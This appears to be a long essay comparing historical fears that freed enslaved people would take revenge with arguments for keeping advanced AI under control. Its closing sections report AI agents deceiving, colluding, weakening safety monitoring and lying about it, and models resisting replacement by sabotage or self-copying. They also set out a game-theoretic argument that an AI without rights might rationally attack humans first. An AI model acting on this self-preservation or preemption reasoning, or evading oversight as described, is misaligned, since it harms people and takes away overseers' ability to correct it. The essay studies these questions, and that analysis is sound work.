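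John Thompson Brown, a delegate from Petersburg, opposed emancipation by denying that there was any crisis. He said that Virginia had suffered one such revolt in nearly sixty years of independence, and he pointed out that peasants still planted vines on Vesuvius. Brown also disputed Brodnax's figures. Brodnax had calculated that white people in eastern Virginia had outnumbered Black people by 25,000 forty years earlier but were now outnumbered by 81,000. Brown replied that most of this change had happened before 1810, and that in the 1820s the east's enslaved population had grown by almost 9 percent and its white population by almost 8 percent.

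Another delegate had argued that the state could abolish slavery without compensation, just as it could remove a public nuisance. Brown answered that self-preservation sometimes justified preventive measures, but only against a danger that was "urgent, imminent, inevitable". This is a sensible standard, but he applied it only to taking property from owners. If he had applied it to enslaved people too, fear of what a few might do one day could not have justified holding hundreds of thousands of them in Virginia.

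On 25 January the delegates voted 73 to 58 against a motion declaring it expedient to pass laws abolishing slavery (Nat Turner Project, *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832*). They then adopted a compromise by 65 to 58 (*General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832 (3)*). In it they referred to "great evils arising from the condition of the coloured population" and declared that the state should remove free Black people first and wait for public opinion to develop before removing enslaved people. Brodnax voted against both the motion and the compromise.

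A bill to fund removal then failed in the state senate. But on 1 March the House passed stricter rules for enslaved and free Black people by 74 votes to 48, according to the Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, March 1, 1832*. The resulting law barred Black people from preaching and free Black people from carrying guns. Randolph, who had argued for emancipation on grounds of safety, voted for the stricter rules. After the House refused emancipation, tighter control was the only safety measure left.

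### Parliament hears the evidence

White Jamaicans blamed the Baptist missionaries for the revolt and attacked their chapels. This was a political mistake because it gave the missionaries a grievance to take to Britain. William Knibb, one of the missionaries who had interviewed Sharpe in jail, told large British audiences about slavery and testified before a committee of the House of Lords. He told the Lords how Sharpe, who had planned the strike, described the oath. Virginia's delegates had Turner's published confession, but it described a war rather than a demand for wages.

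The House of Commons set up its own Select Committee on the Extinction of Slavery in 1832. It examined whether freed people would support themselves by working, and whether granting freedom or withholding it carried more danger of an upheaval. Clay and others usually left out the second question or answered it by assertion.

William Shand, who had managed estates with up to 20,000 enslaved people, told the Select Committee on the Extinction of Slavery that he could not recall one freed person in Jamaica who worked in the fields for wages. He thought food grew so easily there that, once a man had planted enough plantains, he could feed himself by working one day a year. He also said enslaved Jamaicans were more contented than poor people in Britain. Shand expected emancipation to ruin the planters, whereas Canning had warned that it would create a monster.

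Shand's evidence was weak. He had left Jamaica in 1826 and admitted that he remembered only a few field workers who had gained their freedom. Members asked him about a district where free people were said to work for wages, but he had not been there for twelve years. Sharpe's strike was better evidence, since thousands of people had risked their lives to demand paid work. But their demand could not prove that they would stay on the sugar estates once they had other choices, which was what planters most wanted to know.

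The committee published its evidence in August 1832 without recommending a plan. That winter Britain held its first general election under the Reform Act, which had given more people the vote and abolished many seats controlled by rich patrons. In 1833 the new Parliament passed the Abolition Act, which paid owners twenty million pounds and imposed years of apprenticeship on formerly enslaved people.

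### Why the two legislatures decided differently

If emancipation led to a massacre, it would happen thousands of miles from Members of Parliament, whereas eastern Virginia's delegates were voting about their own neighbourhoods. Distance may have made British politicians careless about white colonists' lives, but it also freed them from the colonists' fear and financial interest. They had been just as distant from enslaved people while they kept slavery going.

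In Virginia, most of the votes for abolition came from western delegates, whose region had few enslaved people. The counties beyond the Allegheny Mountains held about 15,000 of the state's 470,000. Brodnax counted only five or six eastern supporters of Randolph's plan. Eastern delegates had more to fear from emancipation, but they also represented nearly all the large slaveholders, so the vote can't show whether fear or financial interest mattered more.

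The rules of representation in Virginia also favoured slavery. Eastern Virginia had 54 percent of the white population but 78 of the 134 seats in the House, or 58 percent. This advantage probably did not decide the vote, because dividing the seats by white population would have moved five or six to the west, and the abolition motion needed eight delegates to change sides. Enslaved people could not vote in Virginia or Britain. But Jamaica's planters, as colonists, could not vote for members of Parliament either, and the Reform Act had weakened their supporters there.

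Compensation was far easier for Britain than for Virginia. Brown valued the people enslaved in Virginia at $100 million, nearly a third of the state's wealth, and thought removing them would cost another $15 million. The state spent less than $450,000 a year, and slaveholders would have had to pay much of the tax that funded their own compensation. Parliament had no removal to pay for, and its £20 million in compensation was about two fifths of a year's government spending. People who had never owned anyone in Jamaica would pay most of it.

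The Jamaican rebels' conduct made emancipation easier to defend in Britain. Abolitionists could describe Sharpe's followers as workers who wanted wages and had killed few people. Virginians who supported emancipation could not say this of Turner's followers, who had killed children. Garrison wrote that he did not justify Turner's revolt, though he also declared that his predictions were coming true. The Virginia delegates did not weigh the two revolts against each other. They voted less than a month after Jamaica's began, and on 18 January Brown still said that the only revolt in the West Indies had been in Saint-Domingue. He had evidently not heard about Jamaica, and he also left out the revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823.

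### How American slaveholders read the Caribbean

The historian Edward Rugemer argues that American slaveholders learned from these Caribbean revolts to fear abolitionists in particular. Grant's review of his book notes that he distinguishes this from the general fear of revolt that slaveholders have felt in every period. By the 1820s the revolts in Barbados and Demerara had convinced many Southerners that the Edwards thesis was right. The Jamaican revolt seemed to confirm it again, and this time emancipation followed. Many slaveholders concluded that letting abolitionists speak freely would lead to revolt and then to abolition.

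Rugemer's evidence comes largely from newspapers, which carried Caribbean news quickly to American readers. Northern papers printed three times as much about Demerara in 1823 as they had about Barbados in 1816, while the *Charleston Mercury* stopped covering such subjects. Rugemer links this fear of revolt to the doctrine of states' rights through Robert Turnbull, who wrote in the *Mercury* that South Carolina had to keep outsiders from interfering with slavery. On this view, even a debate in Congress was a threat, because criticism of slavery could start a revolt.

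This explains why many Southerners responded to Jamaica by trying to silence critics of slavery. Brown reasoned the same way when he blamed the Haitian Revolution on speeches in the French assembly and warned Virginia's delegates about their own. But Virginia's debate shows that discussing abolition openly did not have to cause a revolt. The delegates debated it for two weeks in front of a crowded gallery, and newspapers printed their speeches, yet no large revolt followed in Virginia or any other Southern state before the Civil War. The test is imperfect, because the delegates rejected abolition, so enslaved people had little reason to believe that freedom was near, and they had just seen white people's reprisals after Turner's revolt.

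Grant finds Rugemer persuasive but thinks he neglects causes within the United States, such as reactions to emancipation in the North. The Virginia debate supports her criticism, since Brodnax and Brown spent much more time on property, taxes and the quarrel between east and west than on the Caribbean. Rugemer's argument works better for the years after 1833, when Americans had British emancipation to argue about. The American consul in Jamaica sent home reports of disaster that influenced Calhoun. William Ellery Channing, a famous Unitarian minister who had distrusted radical abolitionists, came to support immediate emancipation partly because of the British example.

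### Was harsher treatment to blame in Jamaica?

Abolitionists such as Buxton believed that greater suffering made revolt more likely. If so, the Jamaican estates that rebelled should have been among the harshest. Ward tested this with the registers of enslaved people that owners had to complete from 1817 and update every three years until 1832.

Ward disagreed with other historians who took the growing excess of deaths over births in those years as a sign of worsening treatment. Owners had bought no new captives from Africa since 1807, so the African-born were growing old and dying, which raised the death rate even if conditions stayed the same. The Jamaican-born population, which Ward examined separately, was replacing itself by the late 1820s, and many more young children were surviving. Rates of running away and of convictions in the slave courts stayed steady across the island, and were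 usually below average on the estates that later rebelled.

The Baptists were stronger in the rebel districts than elsewhere. Enslaved men led Baptist congregations with less supervision from missionaries than in other denominations, which gave Sharpe and his allies a network of trusted organizers. Ward attributes the revolt to news of the British demand for immediate emancipation, which spread through this network, rather than to worsening conditions.

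This is strong evidence against Buxton's claim. It gives some support to the Edwards thesis, since news from abolitionists seems to explain when the revolt came, and religious organization explains where. It also counts against some planters' view that kinder treatment would keep enslaved people content, because conditions were apparently stable or improving before the largest revolt in Jamaica's history.

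But Ward's comparison can't rule out slavery as a cause. Everyone on those estates was enslaved, whether or not they rebelled, so comparing estates can only identify what made some more likely to rebel than others. Births, deaths and convictions are also poor evidence of how often people were whipped or raped, or had relatives sold. And the strikers were demanding wages and freedom, not a return to a milder form of slavery. Robert Gardner, one of the revolt's military leaders, remembered Sharpe telling people that God had never meant them to be slaves. Someone who believed that would have had a reason to strike however well their estate was run.

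Planters could have used Ward's findings to justify closing the chapels. But Sharpe's network may also have limited the killing, since it gave thousands of people a plan other than massacre. Breaking up the network might have led to a smaller revolt with more murders.

### Did the Baptist War end British slavery?

Ward writes that Parliament abolished slavery because of the Baptist War, to prevent further disorder. Fiddes goes further, claiming that the oppressed "largely liberated themselves". Historians such as Seymour Drescher give more credit to campaigning in Britain, where more than a million people signed petitions against slavery in 1833.

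The order of events favours the campaigners. British abolitionists had begun demanding immediate emancipation, and the fight over parliamentary reform had started, before Sharpe's strike. In January 1832 Brodnax, a slaveholder with no reason to flatter abolitionists, told the Virginia House that if the Reform Bill passed, one of the new Parliament's first acts would be to free the West Indies. He did not mention a revolt in Jamaica, and the news had probably not reached him, so he based his prediction on British politics alone.

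He could not have known that it would come as early as 1833, and the revolt probably hastened it. The revolt showed ministers that delay could lead to another military campaign, and it sent missionaries home with first-hand accounts just before a general election. Some of those petitions therefore owed a good deal to what enslaved people had done in Jamaica. But a revolt was not enough by itself. When thousands of people rose in Demerara in 1823, also killing few white people, the government went no further than Canning's order for Trinidad.

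## Whether freed people took revenge

Until the 1830s both sides of the debate argued mostly from Haiti. British abolition gave them more cases. Between 1834 and 1865 Britain, France, Denmark and the United States freed about five million people, and observers could check whether the freed people killed their former owners, as Clay and Dew had predicted. Lydia Maria Child, an American novelist and abolitionist, examined the evidence in *The Right Way the Safe Way*, a tract she published in 1860 to persuade Americans that immediate emancipation was safe.

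### Antigua, 1834

Antigua, a British sugar island in the eastern Caribbean, was the closest test of immediate freedom. The Abolition Act let colonies skip apprenticeship, and Antigua's legislature freed everyone outright on 1 August 1834. Child put the island's population at 29,537 enslaved people, 3,895 free people of colour and 1,980 white people. Clay had judged the safety of emancipation by the ratio of Black people to white, and by that measure Antigua was far riskier than any American state.

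The legislators had financial motives. Samuel Baijer, who had led the island's opposition to abolition, told a meeting of planters that he could run his estate at least a third more cheaply with free workers. Another planter agreed but thought it unwise to say so in public, because Parliament might hear of it and withhold the compensation.

Many white residents were frightened anyway. Several American ships left the harbour on 31 July because their crews feared that freed people would destroy the island the next day. Some families sat up until midnight in case the bell that announced freedom was also the signal for a massacre. Thousands of freed people spent that midnight in chapels, and on Monday most of them went back to the fields. On one estate the workers stood idle with their hoes until the owner arrived. They wanted to know what he would pay and started work once he had agreed terms.

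The governor used to call out the militia every Christmas, when enslaved people had a holiday and gathered in large numbers. In December 1834 he announced that this was no longer necessary "in consequence of the abolition of slavery". By 1836 the army was advertising for freedmen to join one of its West India regiments, which meant arming them.

Much of this account comes from *Emancipation in the West Indies* (1838), for which James Thome, a Kentucky slaveholder's son, and Horace Kimball, a New Hampshire editor, interviewed planters on the island. They were not neutral. Weber (2007), in a thesis of the same title, explains that the American Anti-Slavery Society commissioned them to advocate immediate emancipation as well as report on it. Child then chose the passages that suited her case.

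Still, their witnesses included men who had long feared the people they held. Samuel Barnard had managed estates for 44 years and lived in the house where enslaved people had murdered his grandfather in bed. He said that freed people had made no disturbance. A manager named Armstrong, the only white person on his estate, used to lie awake planning to scare off attackers by rushing at them in a white sheet, like a ghost. He now had "the utmost confidence" in his workers. Dr Nugent, the Speaker of the Assembly, said that nobody dreaded revenge, not even the planters who had been cruelest. The least enthusiastic manager in Child's selection, whose workers kept leaving for jobs in the nearby port, agreed that the danger of insurrection was gone.

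Antigua's planters had chosen to skip apprenticeship, so they had a reason to tell visitors that the choice had worked. The governor's decision about the militia is better evidence, because he would have been reckless to make it if he still expected a massacre.

Many American readers ignored such reports. William Ellery Channing complained in *Emancipation* (1840) that they did so because the reports' authors "bear an unpopular name". He recommended a new report by Joseph John Gurney, an English Quaker with no ties to American abolitionists. But Gurney was Buxton's brother-in-law, so he was not a neutral witness either.

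### The other British colonies

The protests of August 1834 took place mainly in colonies that had kept apprenticeship. In St Kitts, people refused to work without wages until the governor declared martial law. In Essequibo, on the South American mainland, a man named Damon raised a flag at a peaceful protest, and the authorities hanged him. Neither group of protesters killed anyone. When the colonies ended apprenticeship on 1 August 1838, freed people did not massacre their former owners in any colony.

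Planters gave freed people new reasons for anger. In Jamaica, many planters evicted them from the cottages where they had lived since childhood and destroyed their vegetable plots. Thousands of freed people responded by moving away and buying land. James Phillippo, a Baptist missionary, estimated in 1843 that Jamaica had about 200 new villages, on at least 100,000 acres. Residents named some villages after Wilberforce, Buxton and other abolitionists, and gave their homes names such as "A Little of my Own".

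Supporters of the argument from fear had also predicted that emancipation would ruin planters, and in Jamaica they were partly right. By 1850 planters there had abandoned 400,000 acres of sugar and coffee land. However, they had been complaining of ruin since the 1790s, and in the 1840s Parliament began to remove the tariff that had protected their sugar from foreign competition. But in British Guiana, Trinidad, Barbados and Antigua, according to William Sewell of the New York Times, whom Child cites, combined exports rose from 187 million pounds of sugar a year in the four years before emancipation to 265 million in the late 1850s.

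British Guiana and Trinidad owed much of their growth to indentured workers from India. Barbados more than doubled its exports without them, but it had almost no spare land, so freed people had little choice but to work on the estates. Jamaica's planters lost money partly because freed people there had somewhere else to go. The planters' loss is a weak reason for keeping anyone enslaved, since it consisted largely of labour they had never paid for.

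### The French and Danish islands, 1848

Violence did break out in the Danish West Indies in July 1848, where enslaved people expected freedom but did not yet have it. The king of Denmark had decreed in July 1847 that children born from then on would be free and that everyone else would have to wait until 1859. According to Child, people grew restless at hearing of a freedom they could not have, especially after France freed people on neighbouring islands. The rebels destroyed a good deal of property, and the governor proclaimed immediate freedom. Child writes that few people died except enslaved people whom the authorities executed.

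The worst killing happened in Martinique. The new republican government in Paris had decided on emancipation that spring, but the decree had not yet arrived. On 22 May a crowd in the port of Saint-Pierre surrounded a house where armed white men had taken refuge. Someone inside fired, and the crowd burned the house down with about thirty people in it, including women and children. The governor proclaimed emancipation the next day without waiting for the decree.

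These deaths support the first premise of the argument from fear, since some enslaved people in Martinique were willing to kill white families. But the people who burned the house were still legally enslaved, and the killing stopped once they were free. Martinique is therefore better evidence that delaying a promised freedom is dangerous than that granting it is.

### Child's verdict

Child concluded that "not one white person has ever been killed" or wounded in violence that accompanied immediate emancipation. Her wording excludes the fire at Saint-Pierre, which happened the day before emancipation. She did not mention the fire, and she quoted a French politician who said that the change had taken place without disorder. Her claim also leaves out the 1801 uprising of plantation workers in Saint-Domingue, though that came eight years after emancipation.

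Some of her other cases were wrong. She wrote that the Dutch had abolished slavery in their West Indian colonies in 1857, "with perfect safety", but people in Suriname remained enslaved until 1863. The people Britain freed from legal restrictions in South Africa in 1828 were mostly Khoikhoi, who had suffered forced labour but were not legally slaves.

Even without these errors, Child had a strong list of safe emancipations, including those in the British colonies, Mexico and several South American republics. Her opponents answered with the 1804 massacre in Haiti. Child spent most of her tract on wages, exports and land values, and only about eight pages on whether emancipation was safe. By 1860 she most needed to correct the belief that emancipation had ruined the West Indies.

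### The Christmas scare of 1865

In late 1865, after the Civil War, many white Southerners became convinced that freed people would rise at Christmas, slaughter them and take their land. The historian Dan Carter called the expected race war "a drama of the imagination". The Louisiana records examined in *The Politics of Terror* (de Vries, 2015) support him. Colonel Crandal, who commanded federal troops in the north-west of the state, reported that the scare was unfounded. Officers who investigated similar rumours elsewhere found no plan for a rising, and none took place that Christmas.

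Freed people did expect land that Christmas, because they believed the government had promised it to them. On 24 December Elizabeth Scofield wrote to her father from a plantation in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, that they wanted "lands, houses, homes, horses, mules, farming implements" and a year's provisions. Their belief had some basis. That summer the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency responsible for freed people, had briefly tried to give them land that planters had abandoned or the government had confiscated, until President Andrew Johnson stopped it. Steven Hahn, another historian of the scare, thinks the rumours about land also helped freed people bargain, because someone who expected a farm in January could refuse a bad labour contract in December.

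White landowners had some reason to worry about their property, but they described freed people's demand for farms as a plot to murder them. Federal officers disagreed about whether the landowners really believed this. One inspector thought white people had invented the danger to excuse their own attacks on freed people. Captain Thomas Kennedy thought they were really afraid, even though there was no danger. Probably each officer was right about some white people.

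The army treated the two sets of false beliefs differently. Kennedy passed on orders to tell freed people that they would not receive land at Christmas, but said nothing about correcting white people's belief in a rising. General Baird, who commanded in Louisiana, told freed people to look for work with white landowners, who would soon "become your best friends". Some local white militias used the rumours to justify taking Black people's guns. De Vries argues that the army's mild response taught former Confederates that they could persecute Black people almost without punishment.

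When fighting did break out, white leaders could interpret it as the Black violence they expected. Baptists and the American Civil War's *December 29, 1865* describes how leaders in Richmond blamed a Christmas riot in Alexandria, Virginia, on Black aggression.

### Killings in the American South

White people did most of the large-scale killing that followed emancipation in the United States. President Johnson sent Carl Schurz, a Union general, to tour the South in 1865. In *Report on the Condition of the South*, Schurz described many attacks on freed people in detail and found that white Southerners were reluctant to accept emancipation. Three of the best-known massacres took place over the next eight years.

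| Place and date | What led to it | Black people killed | White people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, May 1866 | A clash between police and recently discharged Black soldiers | 46 | 2 |
| New Orleans, July 1866 | A convention that planned to give Black men the vote | at least 34 | 3 or 4, mostly supporters of the convention |
| Colfax, Louisiana, April 1873 | A disputed election for state offices | roughly 60 to 150 | 3 |

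In Memphis, white mobs that included policemen also raped at least five Black women and burned Black churches, schools and homes. At Colfax, Black men were defending the courthouse for the officials they thought had won the election. A larger white force with a small cannon overwhelmed them and shot many after they had surrendered. Federal prosecutors won convictions against only three attackers, and the Supreme Court threw those out in 1876.

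Mobs and small groups killed many more people one or a few at a time. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Reconstruction in America* counts about 2,000 Black victims of lynching between 1865 and 1876. The organization has documented more than 4,400 others from 1877 to 1950. These totals are minimums because many killings were never recorded. Some freed people killed white people too, and nobody has a complete count of those deaths either. But there is no American case in which freed people set out to massacre their former owners.

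### Morant Bay, 1865

The Morant Bay rebellion is the hardest British case for the view that emancipation was safe. On 11 October 1865, Paul Bogle, a Baptist deacon, led several hundred Black people into Morant Bay, a small town in eastern Jamaica. They took guns from the police station and confronted a volunteer militia outside the courthouse, where the parish council was meeting. Some marchers threw stones, the militia fired, and the crowd attacked and set fire to the courthouse. According to Hodder Education Magazines' *The Morant Bay rebellion in Jamaica*, by the end of the day the crowd had killed 18 people and wounded 31, and seven of its own members were dead.

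Jamaica had gone through two years of drought, and the American Civil War had raised the price of cotton clothing. Fewer than 2,000 of about 440,000 people could vote in the 1864 election. Most of the magistrates in the parish were planters or managed estates for them, so a tenant with a grievance against a landowner usually had to take it to a planter or an estate manager.

Britain sent a Royal Commission, which questioned 730 witnesses. Papers Past's *The Insurrection in Jamaica* reprints the commission's conclusions from an 1866 newspaper. The commissioners found that the rioters had planned to resist the authorities, that their main aim was to hold land without paying rent, and that they did not trust the courts. They also found that "not a few" had hoped to get what they wanted by killing or expelling the island's white inhabitants. This last finding is close to what Clay and Jefferson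 had predicted, and the commissioners who made it also condemned the government's reprisals.

Charles Buxton, a member of Parliament and the son of the antislavery leader, disputed this finding in July 1866. According to Hansard, he conceded that the leaders probably meant to harm or even murder two men, the chief magistrate and a clergyman. But he pointed out that the rioters held the town all night after the fight without touching another white person. For the next few days they controlled a district with 100 to 200 English people in it and fatally injured two men there. One was a planter named Hire, who had tried to expel people from land they were farming. When some of the rioters came back and found another wounded man, they nursed him. One of the dead at the courthouse, Charles Price, was Black.

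Buxton was campaigning for the victims of the reprisals, and he could not know what every rioter had wanted. The rioters might also have killed more people if troops had not landed on the fourth day. Even so, Buxton had better evidence about the movement as a whole, because he relied on what the rioters did when nobody could stop them, while the commissioners relied partly on reports of what people had said.

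The government killed more than twenty people for each person the rioters had killed. Governor Edward Eyre declared martial law in the area, and troops and courts martial went on killing people for weeks after resistance had ended. The commissioners counted 439 dead, at least 600 people flogged and 1,000 homes burned, according to an 1866 Illustrated London News report reprinted on The Victorian Web. The National Archives' *The Morant Bay Rebellion, October 1865* puts the dead at 469. Huzzey, in *Jamaica's Morant Bay Rebellion*, quotes a soldier who praised the "splendid service" of shooting Black men who could not account for themselves.

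False reports made the reprisals worse. In a despatch that The Gazette printed, Eyre repeated a story that the rioters had cut out the clergyman's tongue while he was alive. Doctors who had examined the bodies later told the commission that this was untrue. Eyre also blamed women in the crowd for the supposed atrocities. A court martial sentenced one young woman to death and recommended mercy, but Brigadier Nelson hanged her because he had heard that women had committed atrocities. Buxton argued that a few minutes' questioning would have shown the stories were false.

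He also rejected the excuse that terror was necessary because the authorities were weak. By his count, Eyre soon had nearly 3,000 soldiers and sailors, plus volunteers, against rioters who never tried to fight the troops. The British government praised Eyre's quick initial response but dismissed him for what followed. The frightened Jamaican assembly abolished itself, and Britain ruled the island without an elected legislature for almost twenty years.

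### Two lessons from Jamaica

Slavery was over in Jamaica and almost over in the United States, so people who had opposed emancipation now used Morant Bay against Black political rights. In January 1866, *Negro Equality*, an article in the Maryland newspaper The Republican Citizen, quoted an English paper's view that it was "absurd to confide any political power" to Black Jamaicans, and warned Americans against making the same mistake. The historian James Anthony Froude still used the rising this way in 1888. In *The English in the West Indies or the bow of Ulysses*, he recalled seeing it as a sign that the two races would collide, and also mentioned the massacre in Haiti.

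Others concluded that Britain had done too little for freed people. In *Reconstruction*, an open letter to President Johnson, the French writer Agénor de Gasparin said that giving people liberty while refusing them equality was "at once too much and too little". He warned the United States not to stop halfway, as Jamaica's colonists had. *Jamaica’s Morant Bay Rebellion and the Making of Radical Reconstruction* (Rugemer 2019) finds that the rising also alarmed American politicians, who saw it as showing the danger of emancipation without political rights. *These Things Happened* (Russell 2025) argues that the end of the American Civil War and the debates about Reconstruction had helped to shape the rising itself.

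The Royal Commission's findings about the causes fit Gasparin's reading better. Jamaicans had been fully free for 27 years, and many of the rioters were too young to remember slavery. Their complaints were about land and the courts, and a fairer government could have dealt with both. The Maryland paper's explanation was also wrong about Jamaica, because hardly any Black Jamaicans could vote.

### Jefferson's forecast, cause by cause

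Some of the causes Jefferson named for the race war he expected did appear after emancipation. White prejudice outlasted slavery, as the killings at Memphis and Colfax show. Freed people also faced the "new provocations" he predicted, such as the evictions and biased courts that helped cause the rising at Morant Bay.

Jefferson was mostly wrong that Black people's memories of their injuries would lead them to take revenge. Freed people in Antigua and Louisiana had suffered everything he described, and many lived within walking distance of the people who had done it to them, but very few retaliated. He was also wrong that one race would exterminate the other. White hostility turned out to be the greater danger, so protecting freed people from their white neighbours would have saved more lives than delaying their freedom.

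### Freedom without power

Former slaveholders and their allies kept most of the land and the courts nearly everywhere, and they could usually call on troops. A freed man in Jamaica who killed a planter could expect to hang, and after October 1865 he could expect soldiers to burn his village too. Freed people seldom attacked their former owners under these conditions, but some may have wanted revenge and judged it hopeless. We therefore cannot infer from their restraint whether they had forgiven their former owners.

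Someone who had feared emancipation could therefore reply that apprenticeship and strict policing had prevented revenge. Antigua skipped apprenticeship and was calmer than St Kitts, which had it, and this counts against apprenticeship as a safety measure. The comparison does not show whether policing helped, since Antigua still had white magistrates and British forces within reach.

The reply also undermines the use of fear to defend slavery. If magistrates and soldiers could keep the peace among free people, there had always been a safe way to free them, and the fifth premise of the argument was false. Clay could have answered that the South had no imperial army to call on, but the federal government had the means to send troops.

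There is much less evidence about freed people who had real power. In Saint-Domingue they had an army from 1793, and the general massacre came only after the French invasion. In the United States about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, many of them straight out of slavery, and thousands garrisoned Southern towns in 1865 without massacring the white residents. But they served under white officers and military law, which restricted what they could do.

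South Carolina comes closest to a test of whether freed people would use political power for revenge. More than half its people had been enslaved in 1860, so by Clay's reasoning it was among the most dangerous places in the country to free anyone. From 1868 Black men made up most of its voters and held most of the seats in the lower house of the legislature. They voted for public schools and higher land taxes, and set up a commission that bought land and resold it in small farms. They did not confiscate their former enslavers' estates or put their former enslavers on trial. Their power was limited, because white politicians still held the governorship and federal troops were in the state. In 1876 armed white clubs known as the Red Shirts killed and intimidated Black voters and helped bring the government down.

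## The case for keeping advanced AI under control, and its critics

People who want to keep advanced AI under human control also base their argument on a prediction. They expect some future systems to pursue goals that nobody meant to give them, and they think a capable enough system could do catastrophic harm as a result. They conclude that people must always be able to correct such a system or shut it down, and some oppose AI rights because rights might make that harder. Some critics reply that a system without rights has more reason to resist. Others say that total control could wrong the system itself.

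### Misalignment, moral status and rights

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals, or use of means, that its makers and users did not intend. It can arise because developers train these systems instead of programming each response. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, and developers hope the rewards teach the right goal. Salib and Goldstein describe a boat-racing video game in which developers wanted a system to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. In another game, the reward was sound, but the system learned to collect shields while surrounded by monsters and kept collecting them in a world without monsters.

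Such mistakes are harmless in a game. The worry about more capable systems also depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A system cannot reach its goal after somebody has shut it down or given it a different one. A system that could plan would therefore have a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal, even if it bore its owners no resentment.

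A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, so that others can wrong it. Nobody knows whether any AI system has moral status. Some philosophers think being conscious is enough to have it, others also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and a few think it depends on having goals instead. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness.

AI rights are proposed legal protections or powers that an AI system itself would hold, such as owning property, making contracts or continuing to exist. Legal rights and moral status do not always go together. Corporations can own property and sue people although nobody thinks they feel pain, and many countries protect animals from cruelty without treating them as legal persons.

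### Why some safety advocates oppose AI rights

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has made the safety argument against AI rights most directly. In June 2025 he warned that current models were already showing deception and self-preservation (Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*). That December he told the Guardian that giving such systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down" (*AI showing signs of self-preservation*).

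Bengio would prefer to avoid the problem by building his proposed "Scientist AI", which would be very good at solving problems but would have few ways to act on the world and few lasting goals of its own. If it worked, people could get many of the benefits of advanced AI without creating an agent that might resist them.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worries more about human psychology. In an August 2025 essay quoted by Willison, a software developer, Suleyman feared that many people would come to believe in "the illusion of AIs as conscious entities" and demand rights for them. He called this "a dangerous turn in AI progress" and wanted companies to build systems with as few signs of consciousness as possible. In a reply reported by Fortune (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth also wanted to avoid conscious-seeming AI, but he called it a design choice and rejected Suleyman's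 view that it was inevitable.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) name two more prominent opponents, the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They cite a January 2026 Davos panel for the view that humanity could do nothing more foolish than give robots rights and then build superintelligence. Tegmark also coordinated the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which calls for a ban on legal personhood for AI.

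Bengio's objection would hold even if AI systems had moral status, because it concerns what people could no longer do if those systems had rights. Suleyman's objection depends on AI systems not being conscious. If he is right, giving them rights would make people somewhat less safe and benefit no one. But a system that developers had trained never to show signs of consciousness might still be conscious, and the training would have removed some of the evidence.

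### What AI agents did in 2026

The evidence for the forecast now includes a real incident as well as video games and thought experiments. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test it had run in July. The testers had left internet access on and turned off the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

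By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Later that month, ABC News reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said harmless over-persistence might be the cause but it had no satisfying explanation.

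*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) discusses the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack. METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents joined in out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Some agents gave up points on their own tasks to test techniques for the others.

These cases are strong evidence that capable systems will use means nobody intended, and that a model can describe an act as harmful and still do it. They are weaker evidence that systems will try to escape human control permanently, because the agents, as reported, seem to have been pushing too hard at a task or helping one another. Experiments provide more direct evidence of resistance. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of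 the models made subtle deliberate mistakes, tried to disable their oversight, or tried to copy themselves to other servers. The researchers set up those situations to test for such behavior, so the results can't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

### Why an AI without rights might strike first

Salib and Goldstein accept much of the safety forecast but think present law makes the danger worse, because it treats an AI system as property that its owner may delete or retrain at will. If a system's goals overlap 40 percent with its owner's, the owner has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80 percent, and a system that could plan would foresee this.

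They model the situation as a game in which AI and humanity each choose to attack or ignore the other. A human "attack" includes shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI "attack" is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
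| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked.

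The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker takes what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of it, and that striking is better than waiting. The result resembles the older claim that bondage leads to revolt, except that the AI system rebels because it expects people to shut it down, whether or not it suffers.

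Threatening to punish the system would not help, because it already expects the worst. A treaty not to attack would also fail, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

A legal right not to be deleted looks more promising. In the second version of the game, this right stops people from destroying the AI but still lets them make it work for them. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get 3,500.

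But this peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer using the system to leaving it alone, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. The system might also doubt that people would go on honouring a right that costs them money. In this version, it would also be dangerous for people to stop exploiting the AI and leave it alone, because it would then do best by attacking them.

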